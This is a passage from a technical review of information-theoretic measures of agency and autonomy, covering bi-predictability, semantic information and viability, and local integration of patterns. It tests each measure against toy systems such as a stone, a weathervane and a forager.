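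The environment nearly always determined the next pattern. For the change from one form of the glider to the other, only 32 of 32,800 cases had an alternative, which gives an entropy of about 0.011 bits. For the change back, the entropy was about 0.065 bits. The environment left more uncertainty about the next pattern than the system did in only one of the reported transitions, when a pattern called tetrisL turned into a blinker, a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical.

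They say that this does not make tetrisL an agent, and that it isn't choosing to become a blinker. They claim only that the possibility of choosing seems to exist there, for some more complex system to exploit. Even that seems generous, because the toy stone exactly meets their ideal of an environment that leaves many next states open and a system that strongly favours one of them. Given only the weather, either face is equally likely to be up next, but the face that is up now determines the next one.

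Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands would not count the stone, because they restrict the comparison to autonomous systems, whose own organisation leads from one viable state to another. This restriction excludes the stone regardless of its numbers. They are also unsure about half of their ideal, because a system with many likely next states might be easier to exploit than a system with one.

The revised version, *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), defines self-determination as the system having more influence than the environment over the system's next state. It concludes that self-determination is necessary but not sufficient for agency. If influence means predictive information, the forager with a perfect memory casts doubt on the claim that it is necessary. The forager's memory and the location of the food each predict its next state completely, so neither has more influence than the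 other.

### Bi-predictability

None of the measures so far has a separate variable for what a system does. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, add one. They write S for what an agent observes, A for its action and S′ for what it observes next, and define bi-predictability as

P = I(S,A;S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

P is the share of the total uncertainty that the two sides of the interaction can resolve about each other. It can't exceed 1/2. The numerator is at most H(S′) and also at most H(S,A), which is at most H(S) + H(A). The numerator is therefore at most half of H(S) + H(A) + H(S′), which is the denominator.

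Hafez and colleagues argue that agency lowers P below this ceiling. A responsive agent's actions depend on its observations, and this dependence accounts for part of the uncertainty in the denominator without helping to predict the outcome. They call the loss the informational cost of agency. The argument is sound because H(S) + H(A) exceeds H(S,A) by exactly I(S;A). The denominator is therefore at least I(S;A) more than twice the numerator, so P must be below 1/2 whenever actions depend on observations.

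But the converse fails. Plenty of things other than agency lower P. The pebble has no action variable, so we can start with only its position:

P = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2

If we also label its position an action, nothing about the pebble changes and the numerator is still 1 bit, but the denominator gains a term:

P = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3

The stone's score also falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if we label an unrelated coin toss as its action. In a steady state, S and S′ have the same entropy, so P is at most H(S) / (2H(S) + H(A)). Labeling any variable with nonzero entropy as an action therefore lowers the maximum possible score. If that variable has as much entropy as S, the maximum is 1/3.

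This matters for the experiments because Hafez and colleagues report a P of 1/3 as the signature of agency. They used two standard reinforcement learning methods to train 21 controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal with 17 observed variables and 6 motor torques. P averaged 0.33 ± 0.02. For comparison, they cite a P of about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which has no action variable, and 0.275 ± 0.029 for conversations between language models.

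The pendulum result comes from 600 simulations in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026). For the conversations, a small language model talked with three larger ones for more than 4,500 turns. The paper treats the accumulated text as S, the small model's reply as A and the larger model's next message as S′, and calculates the entropies from how often each word fragment appeared. P tracked the similarity of the texts in 29 of 34 conditions, but tracked another model's ratings of reply quality in only 15.

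The pendulum's formula has two terms in the denominator and HalfCheetah's has three, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.33 is not good evidence about agency. A fairer comparison would keep the body and formula the same and replace the trained controller with random or recorded torques.

The estimation method could also produce similar numbers. To calculate entropies from continuous measurements, Hafez and colleagues sorted the values into bins and counted combinations over windows of 300 time steps. If no combination recurred within a window, every entropy and the mutual information would equal log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. P would then be exactly 1/3 for anything with an action variable and exactly 1/2 for anything without one. They grouped the variables by body part to limit the number of combinations, and their other results indicate that some combinations did recur, so this can't be the whole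 explanation. But they used three bins per variable for HalfCheetah, while the pendulum study used 16. They report that four bins gave unreliable entropies for HalfCheetah, and they leave a systematic test of these choices to future work.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* does not rely on P alone. Hafez and colleagues there set three conditions for agency:

- Choice: H(A|S) > 0, so the present state doesn't fully determine the action.
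- Effect: I(A;S′|S) > 0, so the action makes a difference to what happens next.
- Asymmetry: ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′) is not zero, so predicting forwards and inferring backwards are not equally uncertain.

These conditions exclude the pebble with its relabelled position, which has neither choice nor effect. In a steady state, however, the asymmetry condition only repeats the choice condition. Each of its two terms is the joint entropy H(S,A,S′) minus another entropy, so the joint entropy cancels and ΔH simplifies to H(S′) − H(S,A). In a steady state this equals −H(A|S), the negative of the quantity in the choice condition. Without an action variable, ΔH is zero for any system in a steady state. Hafez and colleagues found a ΔH close to zero for the pendulum, even when its motion was chaotic, and took this as a confirmed prediction. But within each window S and S′ are nearly the same list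 of measurements, shifted by one step, so ΔH was almost bound to be close to zero.

For HalfCheetah, ΔH averaged −0.56 ± 0.22. By the definition of ΔH, a negative value means that inferring backwards is more uncertain than predicting forwards. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* interprets the sign this way, but *The Informational Cost of Agency* interprets it the opposite way.

A weathervane can meet all three conditions if we label the wind as its action. The wind isn't determined by which way the vane points, but it changes where the vane points next. ΔH is −1 bit, and P is exactly 1/3. The parity switch gives the same numbers if pulling the cord is its action. We would reject these labels only because we already know that the wind isn't part of the weathervane. Bi-predictability therefore fails the requirement that a measure not depend on actions supplied by hand.

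It may still be useful for detecting when something has gone wrong with a system we already regard as an agent, which is its main purpose for Hafez and colleagues. They disturbed each of the 21 controllers in eight ways, for example by adding noise to its sensors or increasing gravity, and raised an alarm if P, ΔH or either of the two terms in ΔH moved more than three standard deviations from its usual value. This caught 89.3% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows. The same rule applied to the controller's reward caught 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows. Using P alone caught 73.2%.

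The detection rates need to be compared with results from undisturbed runs, though. A single crossing counted as a detection, and each run had about 700 windows after the disturbance began. With normally distributed noise, a quantity would cross the threshold in about two of those windows even without a disturbance. Because the windows overlap, crossings would cluster and some runs would have none, but monitoring four quantities makes a false alarm more likely than monitoring one. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did no dedicated false-positive analysis on undisturbed runs and that they tested the full monitoring system in only one environment. They also say that the results from pendulums, controllers and conversations "are not commensurate experiments", although they consider the agreement between them the best evidence that P measures something general.

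### Systems that change their own rule

A system can also influence its future by changing how it responds to things. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, only the third class of systems can do this. The three classes correspond to three orders of information processing. With X for the input, R for the output and ε for random noise, the orders are:

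| Order | Equation | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| First | R(t) = α(t)X(t) + ε(t) | A thermostat-like switch |
| Second | R(t) = T[X(t)] + ε(t) | A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past voltage |
| Third | R(t) = T_t[X(t)] + ε(t), with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t)) | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

The gain α may drift over time, but only for reasons unrelated to the input. The system applies the transformation T to its input, and the rule G updates T according to the system's own output.

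The paper distinguishes the three devices by driving each with a regular signal and plotting its output against its input. The switch traces two straight lines, one for each of its settings. The ordinary memristor traces the same loop on every cycle, because the current at a given voltage depends on what came before. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifts and changes shape.

Two more tests follow the change over time. One fits a straight line to the input and output in short overlapping windows as the signal's frequency rises from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The slope settles to a constant value for the ordinary memristor but climbs for the adaptive one. The other measures how far the output lags behind the input when the signal changes sign. The lag is zero for the switch, small and constant for the ordinary memristor, and slowly growing for the adaptive one.

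These tests detect that a response is changing, but a changing response isn't enough for the third order. An ordinary resistor is first-order, but its gain can drift as the room warms up. The fitted slope would then drift too, making the resistor look adaptive. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to interfere with the device's feedback on itself and see whether the drift stops. Even then, a modeller can write the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as one more state variable, which is the same difficulty as with the animal's rewired brain.

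The paper does not try to quantify adaptivity precisely. It cautions that a loop in the plot is a sign of memory but doesn't show how much the system remembers or for how long. It treats the third class as only a necessary condition, but also says that adaptivity can be regarded as a minimal expression of agency, which would make a self-adjusting electronic component a minimal agent.

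## Measures of the information a system needs to keep existing

A fossil footprint and a forager with a perfect memory get the same closure score, but only the forager would die if its information were wrong. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this difference by distinguishing syntactic information, which is any correlation between a system and its environment, from semantic information, which is the part of syntactic information that causally helps the system keep existing.

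### The viability value of information

The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the model into a system S and an environment E, and choose a starting distribution over their joint states and a time span τ.
2. Choose a viability function, which assigns a number to how well the system still exists at the end of that span. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main case this is the negative entropy of the system's state, −H(S_τ), so a system that stays within a few of its possible states has high viability.
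3. Run the model from the starting distribution p(s,e) and calculate the viability.
4. Scramble the start by replacing p(s,e) with p(s)p(e), then run the same rule again.
5. Subtract the scrambled viability from the intact one. The difference is the viability value of information.

With negative entropy as the viability function, the result is

ΔV = H(S_τ, scrambled) − H(S_τ, intact)

The amount of information a system needs to keep existing can depend on the time span considered. A bird that has lost track of its food stores is no worse off a minute later, but it may starve over the winter. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest spans between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

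The toy forager starts with the right site in memory. Scrambling gives it the wrong site half the time:

| State after one step | Intact | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, remembering the first site | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Alive, remembering the second site | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Dead | 0 | 1/2 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

The value of the forager's information is therefore 0.5 bits. The imprint has 1 bit of entropy in both runs and scores 0, so scrambling distinguishes it from the forager, which the closure score couldn't do. The stone, the weathervane and the parity switch also score 0, because they start out uncorrelated with their environments and scrambling changes nothing. The pebble in a hollow scores 0.5 bits because it has the same table as the forager.

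The imprint's score would be the same if viability were measured by something other than entropy. The imprint's next state depends only on its present state, and scrambling doesn't change the distribution of present states. Any viability function therefore has the same value in the scrambled and unscrambled runs.

A hurricane is a harder case because it keeps going by drawing on the flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that its information still has little value, because hurricanes moved to other warm waters would be about as viable an hour later. But this result depends on the starting distribution, which they restrict to the Caribbean in summer. If the distribution covered all the world's oceans, hurricanes would be correlated with warm water, because that is where they form. Scrambling would then put many of them over cold water, where they would weaken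 within a few days. Measured over that time, the information would have positive value, although the hurricanes themselves had not changed.

### How much of the information matters

The value measures what a system would lose without its information, but not how much of the information it needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1 bit about which of two places has food and another 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

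Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also use partial scrambles, which merge some of the environment's states using a map φ and keep only the system's correlation with the merged states. The mutual information that remains is I(S;φ(E)). They choose the map that preserves the least information among those that leave viability unchanged. The mutual information left under that map is the amount of semantic information, and its share of the original mutual information is the system's semantic efficiency.

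The toy forager has only two possible environments, so merging them is the same as a full scramble. This lowers the forager's viability, so its whole bit of information is semantic. The imprint has no semantic information, because even a full scramble does not lower its viability.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows which one, so it starts with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. It walks towards the food and eats once it is within one location of it. If the food is in the second, third or fourth location, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. Treating these three cases as one leaves about 1.37 bits of semantic information and gives an efficiency of about 0.6.

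The same method assigns each state of the system a meaning, called its semantic content. This is the probability distribution over environments, given that state, after the best partial scramble. If the agent's memory points to the second location, the semantic content of that state is that the food is equally likely to be in the second, third or fourth location. The memory is more specific, but the extra detail doesn't help the agent survive.

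Information can also reduce an agent's viability. In a variant of the model, the agent knows where the food is and walks away from it. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, but its value is −13.7 bits, compared with +22.1 bits for the agent that seeks food. We need both numbers because the amount counts any information that affects viability, whether it helps or hurts.

The information considered so far is present from the start, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call it stored semantic information. A bacterium that senses its way towards food also acquires information as it moves. For such cases they define observed semantic information, which replaces the initial mutual information with transfer entropy, the sum over time of I(E;S′|S). The closure measures use this same quantity for information flowing in from the environment. The scramble now changes the rule instead of the starting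 distribution, so that the system responds to its surroundings only as well as its own state would allow.

This version is less successful on the toy systems. The weathervane takes in 1 bit per step but scores 0, because scrambling that bit only makes it point in random directions, as it did before. The forager with a perfect memory also scores 0 because it gets no new information from its surroundings. If its memory is right only 90% of the time, 90% of foragers are alive after two steps in the intact run and 81% in the scrambled run. The forager has no senses in this model, so the difference can't be a benefit of observation. Information flows in only because the environment kills foragers that remember the wrong site. The scramble spreads those deaths at random, so some foragers with the wrong memory survive the first step and are at risk again in the second.

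### Entropy and the number of ways to be dead

One of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's two main reasons for measuring viability by entropy is that physics relates entropy to heat and work. Lowering a system's entropy by one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. They use the same figure for the minimum energy needed to acquire a bit of information, so they can compare that energy with the benefit of having the information. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and an agent has time to visit only one. Without the bit that identifies the right place, the agent gets half a million joules less on average. The thermodynamic multiplier is their term for the ratio of the information's value to its amount in bits. For the agent in the row of five locations it is about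 9.5.

The second reason is that living things occupy a tiny part of the space of possible arrangements. If a system has |X| possible states and can maintain itself only in a small set A of them, then approximately

p(A) ≤ (log₂|X| − H(S)) / (log₂|X| − log₂|A|)

For example, if 2¹⁰ of a system's 2¹⁰⁰ states are viable and its entropy is 55 bits, its chance of being in a viable state is at most about one half. Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying alive, but it isn't sufficient, because a system can settle into a few states that are all outside A. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this and also point out that low entropy doesn't preserve identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have it.

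In a small model, the first of these problems can reverse the measure. The toy forager has only one dead state, so a population of foragers that is certainly dead has zero entropy, which is the highest viability possible. A living population has an entropy of 1 bit and is less viable. If death is instead spread evenly over n states, the scrambled entropy rises by half of log₂ n, and the value of the forager's information becomes

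ΔV = 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ n

For n = 16 this is 2.5 bits. The forager behaves as before and is just as likely to survive, so the fivefold increase comes entirely from describing death in more detail.

The table below shows what happens when the forager's memory is right with probability q. The last column uses the probability of being alive as the viability function instead.

| q | Value with 1 dead state (bits) | Value with 16 dead states (bits) | Change in survival probability |
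|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 1.73 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With one dead state, a forager that always remembers the wrong site scores three times as high as one that always remembers the right site, because its information reliably kills it and a certain death in a single state has no entropy. With 16 dead states, the forager that remembers the right site scores higher, as it should. With exactly eight, the misinformed forager's two runs have equal entropy, so both the value and the amount of its semantic information are 0, even though the information is fatal.

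Describing life in more detail has the opposite effect. Suppose the forager also has the hunger clock, which is equally likely to start at any of its four readings and stops at death. The clock adds 2 bits to the living forager's entropy, and with one dead state, the value of a perfect memory falls from 0.5 to −0.5 bits. In general, with m equally likely living states for each remembered site, the value is 0.5 + 0.5 log₂(n/m). The measure therefore fails the requirement that irrelevant detail shouldn't change the score.

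Kolchinsky and Wolpert correct for merged states by adding the entropy hidden inside each one:

H = H(merged states) + Σ p(x) H_int(x)

This restores the value of 2.5 bits when 16 dead states are merged into one, but the modeller still has to specify the hidden entropy. In the model with five locations, it is set at 100 bits for death and 0 for everything else. Uncertainty about which of the model's 180 merged states the agent is in can account for at most 7.5 of the 22.1 bits, so at least 14.6 must come from the value chosen for death.

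This matters less in a full physical model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have roughly 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every living one. Because so few arrangements are alive, a dead population has far more entropy than a living one, and nobody has to choose n. The value is then close to the extra chance of death multiplied by log₂ n. Anyone using a simplified model still has to set n by hand.

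They allow other viability functions. The simplest is the probability that the system is in the viable set, which gives sensible results throughout the table and doesn't change with n or m. But the modeller must say which states are viable, which is easy for a toy forager and very hard for a bacterium.

Another option is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution and the equilibrium one. This has a physical meaning: it is proportional to the work one could extract as the system relaxes. But an open system may have no equilibrium distribution. For example, a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above settles into steady rolling currents. In the toy forager, the only equilibrium is certain death, and the divergence from it is infinite whenever the forager has any chance of being alive. Both runs then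 have infinite viability, so the difference between them is undefined. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also mention measuring how fast probability flows among a system's states, but note that faster flow needn't mean better self-maintenance.

### Searching for agents

The amount of semantic information depends on the division into system and environment, the time span and the starting distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the combination of these three that maximises semantic information. A system would then be an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, and the search would find agents without anyone specifying them in advance. They left both the search and the choice of what to maximise to future work.

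Maximising the amount of semantic information would rank the agent that walks away from food equal to the one that walks towards it, since both have 1.37 bits. Maximising the value avoids this if the model counts the ways of being dead properly. If it has only one dead state, a search over starting distributions would rank the toy forager that always remembers the wrong site above the one that always remembers the right site.

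### Simulated foragers, bacteria and daisies

Later researchers have mostly chosen the agent in advance and asked how much information it needs. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated a forager crossing a square field that starts with 1,000 items of food. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. It collects any item within a distance r and turns towards an item that comes within its sensing distance R, which is four times r. They define the forager's viability as its expected lifetime.

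Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding an error to the direction in which it sets off. At noise level η, the error is equally likely to be any angle up to 180η degrees in either direction, and a detection supplies log₂(1/η) bits of information. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

A small error hardly affected the forager's lifetime, but beyond a critical level the lifetime fell sharply. The geometry explains why. A forager that sets off at a slight angle still passes within r of the food, and it can start to miss only when the sine of the error exceeds r/R. The threshold is therefore

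T_c = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

With R four times r, the forager can be wrong by up to about 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits. The gain in lifetime per extra bit peaks near this point. A forager with a useless sensor still finds some food by accident. It starts with half a tank, but by Sowinski and colleagues' formula it lives on average for 0.83 of the time a full tank would last.

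The threshold stayed in the same place at six speeds and under four search strategies, including random walks and Lévy walks. Sowinski and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. It is limited evidence, because under all four strategies the agent moves in a straight line once it has detected food, and the formula depends only on what happens after that.

Arriving at 3.6 bits also requires relaxing the original definition. A forager that sets off at a slight angle travels slightly farther, and the extra distance shrinks about fourfold with each additional bit but never reaches zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so every bit would count as semantic, and a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many. Ignoring a small loss is reasonable, but the modeller must also choose how much loss to ignore.

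Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as endogenous, meaning that it comes from the dynamics of the system and its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say, more cautiously, that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend the choice by arguing that it applies to any physical system and that almost any goal requires survival. Both descriptions seem partly right for the forager, because the simulation determines how long it lives, but the modellers decided that an empty tank means death.

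Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the framework to a simulated bacterium. It lives on a grid with a source of nutrients that moves at regular intervals. At each step it counts the nutrients in its own cell and the eight around it. If the count is zero or has fallen, the bacterium moves in a random direction; otherwise it goes straight. Its weight starts at 1, drops by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.2 when it finds a nutrient, up to a maximum of 1. It dies when its weight reaches 0, so at full weight it can go 20 steps without food.

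Brand and colleagues measured information with transfer entropy and altered how the bacterium perceives or responds to its surroundings, for example by making it unable to tell some surroundings apart. They found that the amount of information it could use to improve its chances of survival depended heavily on environmental conditions. The same bacterium could therefore get a different score in different surroundings.

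Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, show what happens without scrambling. They adapted a well-known model in which black and white daisies regulate a planet's temperature by absorbing or reflecting sunlight. Their version has four variables: the area covered by each kind of daisy, the temperature and the brightness of the star. Of the 14 ways to divide these into an agent and an environment, they chose the one with the daisies as the agent because it seemed most natural. They measured viability as the average share of the habitable area that daisies covered.

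They left out the interventions because trying all of them is computationally feasible only for the smallest systems. Instead, they compared viability with the mutual information between daisies and environment across many simulated planets. Viability rose sharply at around 2.5 bits and again at around 3.5, then levelled off. Since they hadn't run the interventions, they did not claim to have found a strict threshold.

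At least part of this rise has a simpler explanation. On a planet where the daisies have died out, the area they cover is always zero, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. Low viability therefore leads to low mutual information, whether or not the daisies ever needed the information. Scrambling would distinguish the two explanations.

### Goals, computation and growth

Since 2024, several papers have extended the framework or questioned its reliance on survival. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* distinguishes information that is merely present, information that causal mechanisms can transmit, and information whose use contributes to a specified function. The imprint has the first kind, the weathervane has the second, and the forager has the third if the function is survival. But someone has to specify the function, and they could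 choose one other than survival.

*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines semantic information as what a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence. This makes the framework useful for designing medical devices, which are meant to treat patients rather than preserve themselves. But someone has to specify the goal by hand, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert had wanted to avoid. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) instead focuses primarily on whether information has causal power over a system's future, rather than on the system's viability. It can therefore cover neural networks, which may have no intrinsic connection to survival, but causal power alone doesn't distinguish information that keeps a system going from information that destroys it.

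Having the right information is also different from working out what to do with it. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) separates the two by dividing an agent into a memory and an action. The memory is initially correlated with the environment. It then changes over an interval, and its final state determines the action. The change in the memory is the computation. Given the same initial information, a better computation leads to higher viability after the agent acts. The toy forager has nothing to compute, because its memory already contains the location of the site where it should go.

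The "fitness value of information" measures how much a cue about a changing environment can raise a population's maximum growth rate. A cue can help when different types of organism do well in different conditions. Under suitable assumptions, the mutual information between the cue and the environment determines the size of the increase. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, treat this measure as a special kind of semantic information.

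Bartlett and colleagues propose a laboratory test with simple self-copying molecules in a flow reactor. The light would switch between weak and strong, each favouring a different type of molecule. The mixture left over from one period would act as a memory in the next, and production should increase with the mutual information between successive light conditions. The experiment would test the measure on a physical system, but it isn't clear what the agent would be. No single molecule stores a record of the light, and the researchers say that semantic information operates in individual organisms or other self-maintaining systems, whereas genetic information emerges in populations of replicators.

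## Deciding which variables make up the agent

Someone must decide which variables belong to the system before calculating any of the scores described so far. Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed searching for the division with the most semantic information, but left the search to future work.

A fixed division fails for anything that moves. The glider in the Game of Life, for example, returns to the same shape every four steps, but one cell across and one cell down. If S is the 3 by 3 block of cells that contains the glider now, the glider will have left the block completely after 12 steps, and S will then be scored on nine empty cells. A block large enough to cover the whole route would be mostly empty. A block that moves with the glider only works if the modeller knows the route in advance, but an animal's route depends on what it meets. A living cell poses a similar problem in a model that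 lists particles, because it keeps replacing its molecules.

### Patterns in place of variables

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, look for agents among the patterns that occur in a trajectory instead of among the model's variables. A pattern specifies the values of some variables at some moments and leaves the rest open. A glider's history is a pattern that involves different cells at each step. If the glider starts somewhere else, its history is a different pattern on different cells.

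Looking at several moments together could also help decide what counts as the same thing over time. Suppose two gliders collide and one comes out. Either one glider absorbed the other, or both were destroyed and a new one formed. A method that picks out objects separately at each step can't tell which, since it has no rule for matching the objects before the collision to the one after it. Biehl and colleagues think that evaluating each candidate history as a whole pattern could in principle distinguish the two cases, but they haven't shown that it does for gliders.

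Patterns can't express every property. With two coins, "both heads" is a pattern but "the coins match" isn't, because no single choice of values covers both two heads and two tails. Likewise, "the bird is alive" isn't a pattern in a molecular model, because each molecular history of the bird is a separate pattern, and moving one molecule produces another. To find living things this way, we would still need a method for grouping patterns, or a coarser model in which "alive" is a single value.

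### Specific and complete local integration

Most patterns are arbitrary, such as the state of one cell now and the state of a distant cell ten steps later. Biehl and colleagues single out the patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, an arm makes it much more likely that the rest of a human body is nearby, both now and a moment later, but hardly affects the chance of finding a rock there.

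To measure this, divide a pattern x into parts x₁ to x_k. Specific local integration compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if its parts were independent:

mi(x) = log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_k)) ]

Complete local integration is the lowest value this takes over all the ways of dividing the pattern into two or more parts:

ι(x) = min mi(x)

If ι(x) is greater than 0, Biehl and colleagues call the pattern an ι-entity, after the Greek letter iota.

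For example, the pattern in which a particular face of the toy stone is up for three steps has a probability of 1/2, because the starting face determines the other two. Each part of the pattern also has a probability of 1/2.

| Division of the pattern | Calculation | Specific local integration |
|---|---|---|
| Three single steps | log₂ [(1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2)] | 2 bits |
| One step and the other two together | log₂ [(1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2)] | 1 bit |

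Separating any one step from the other two gives 1 bit, so the stone's complete local integration is 1 bit. Over 100 steps, the finest division would give 99 bits, but the minimum would still be 1 bit.

Taking the minimum prevents unrelated things from counting as one entity. For example, two unrelated stones watched for two steps form a pattern with probability 1/4. The finest division gives 2 bits, which makes the pair look integrated, but dividing the pattern into the two stones' separate histories gives log₂ [(1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = 0. The pair is therefore not an ι-entity, although each stone is.

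Biehl and colleagues prove that we can also find ι-entities by dividing up an entire trajectory. The parts of a division are ι-entities if we can't refine the division without raising its specific local integration. For the two stones, the lowest possible specific local integration is 0, and the finest division that achieves it separates one stone from the other. In other models, several divisions can tie, so ι-entities can overlap.

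The forager also scores 1 bit over three steps. The score is still 1 bit if we add the food's location to the pattern, so the measure gives no reason to prefer the forager alone to the forager and its food together. The weathervane's successive directions are independent and score 0. But the pattern combining the wind's direction now with the vane's direction at the next step scores 1 bit, as the stone does. A cause and its effect can therefore score as high as a thing that persists.

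It also favours rare patterns. The highest scores go to patterns whose parts never occur without one another, and for such a pattern ι(x) = −log₂ p(x). Suppose the forager's memory is right 90% of the time. From the first step onwards, the pattern of staying alive at one particular site has a probability of 0.45 and scores 1.15 bits. The pattern of being dead has a probability of 0.1 and scores 3.32 bits, nearly three times as high, because death is rarer and just as persistent.

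### Experiments on a 4 by 4 grid

Biehl and colleagues had earlier tried the idea in the Game of Life, but they divided each pattern only into single cells, the finest division. Integration requires a positive value for that division, but the pair of stones shows that a positive value isn't sufficient.

They began with patterns covering the whole grid from step 8 to step 10. The blank grid scored 4.9, and the highest score was 85.4. They point out that counting live cells would also distinguish such patterns. The formula gives higher scores to patterns with rare parts, and live cells are rare by step 8 because many runs have died out.

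Biehl and colleagues next took a trajectory with a moving shape and compared all of the roughly 1.7 million patterns that include 14 of the 16 cells at each step. The scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4, and the cells in the best pattern changed from step to step. They take this as a sign that the measure can track something that moves. But the cells in the worst pattern changed too, so a changing set of cells isn't enough to show that the measure is tracking anything.

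Finally, Biehl and colleagues shifted the starting position down by one cell. The cells that had scored 54.4 now scored 39.8, while the same selection, also shifted down by one cell, scored 54.4. The shifted pattern had to get the same score because the grid wraps around at its edges and all starting positions are equally likely. The result confirms that the measure can assign different cells to an entity in different histories, but doesn't show that it finds the right cells. They call the results inconclusive for structures that matter to agency. They had hoped to find familiar shapes such as the blinker, but the grid is so small that no two cells have more than one cell between them.

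### From persisting objects to actions

The measure identifies stones as readily as foragers, so picking out the agents requires further tests. Biehl gives soap bubbles as an example of entities that aren't agents. Half a soap bubble lasts only a split second, so the presence of one half makes the other much more probable.

There is some reason to expect organisms to score higher than rocks. Half a bacterium is much less common than a whole one. A rock's halves are only loosely connected, since half a rock is still a rock, and this should keep its score down because complete local integration depends on the weakest division. But this doesn't distinguish organisms from soap bubbles, and Biehl and colleagues observe that parts of hurricanes and tornadoes are rare too.

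One such test is whether an entity acts. Biehl and Polani say an entity performs an action if another entity could have continued differently in the same surroundings, and they call this alternative a co-action. The action is a value action if the two continuations give different values to the same variables, and an extent action if they occupy different variables, as when an animal could have stepped left or right. A model that assigns fixed variables to the agent can represent only value actions.

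The toy systems give an awkward result:

| System | ι of S over three steps | Does S act? |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1 bit | yes |
| Weathervane | 0 | not an ι-entity |
| Parity switch | 0 | not an ι-entity |
| Imprint | 1 bit | no |
| Forager | 1 bit | no |
| Pebble in a hollow | 1 bit | no |

The stone acts at every step because, in the same weather, it could have had its other face up and kept it up. The forager never acts because its memory always matches the location of the food, so no other forager is possible with the food in the same place. The autonomy measure reversed the two in the same way, and a result from Biehl and Polani explains why. They prove that, when the agent has fixed variables, actions in their sense occur exactly when the environment doesn't determine the agent's next state.

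Choosing ι-entities doesn't exclude the stone, so that task falls to a later account of goals. Biehl's thesis leaves goal-directedness undefined.

Perception is another possible test. Biehl and Polani distinguish perceptions by their effect on the system's next state, so the stone has only one possible perception and the weathervane has two. This test would exclude the stone, but the weathervane would pass if we counted it as an entity. For patterns, they extend this definition to the influence of the surroundings on a whole set of entities. The extension agrees with the usual definition when the variables are fixed.

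### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two others statistically. If z is what lies inside, s is what lies outside and b is the blanket, then

p(s,z|b) = p(s|b) × p(z|b)

or equivalently I(s;z|b) = 0. For example, suppose someone takes a slightly blurred photograph of a coin and then makes a photocopy of the photograph. The photocopy carries information about the coin, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the photograph. The photograph is therefore a blanket between the other two.

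Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for statistical inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to describe the boundary of a living thing. This was part of his free energy principle, a theory of how organisms persist by keeping their sensory states predictable. His version divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Friston recalculates the blanket as the interactions between particles change, so it can follow an organism that replaces its matter. Biehl objects that this still doesn't determine which object is which after a collision.

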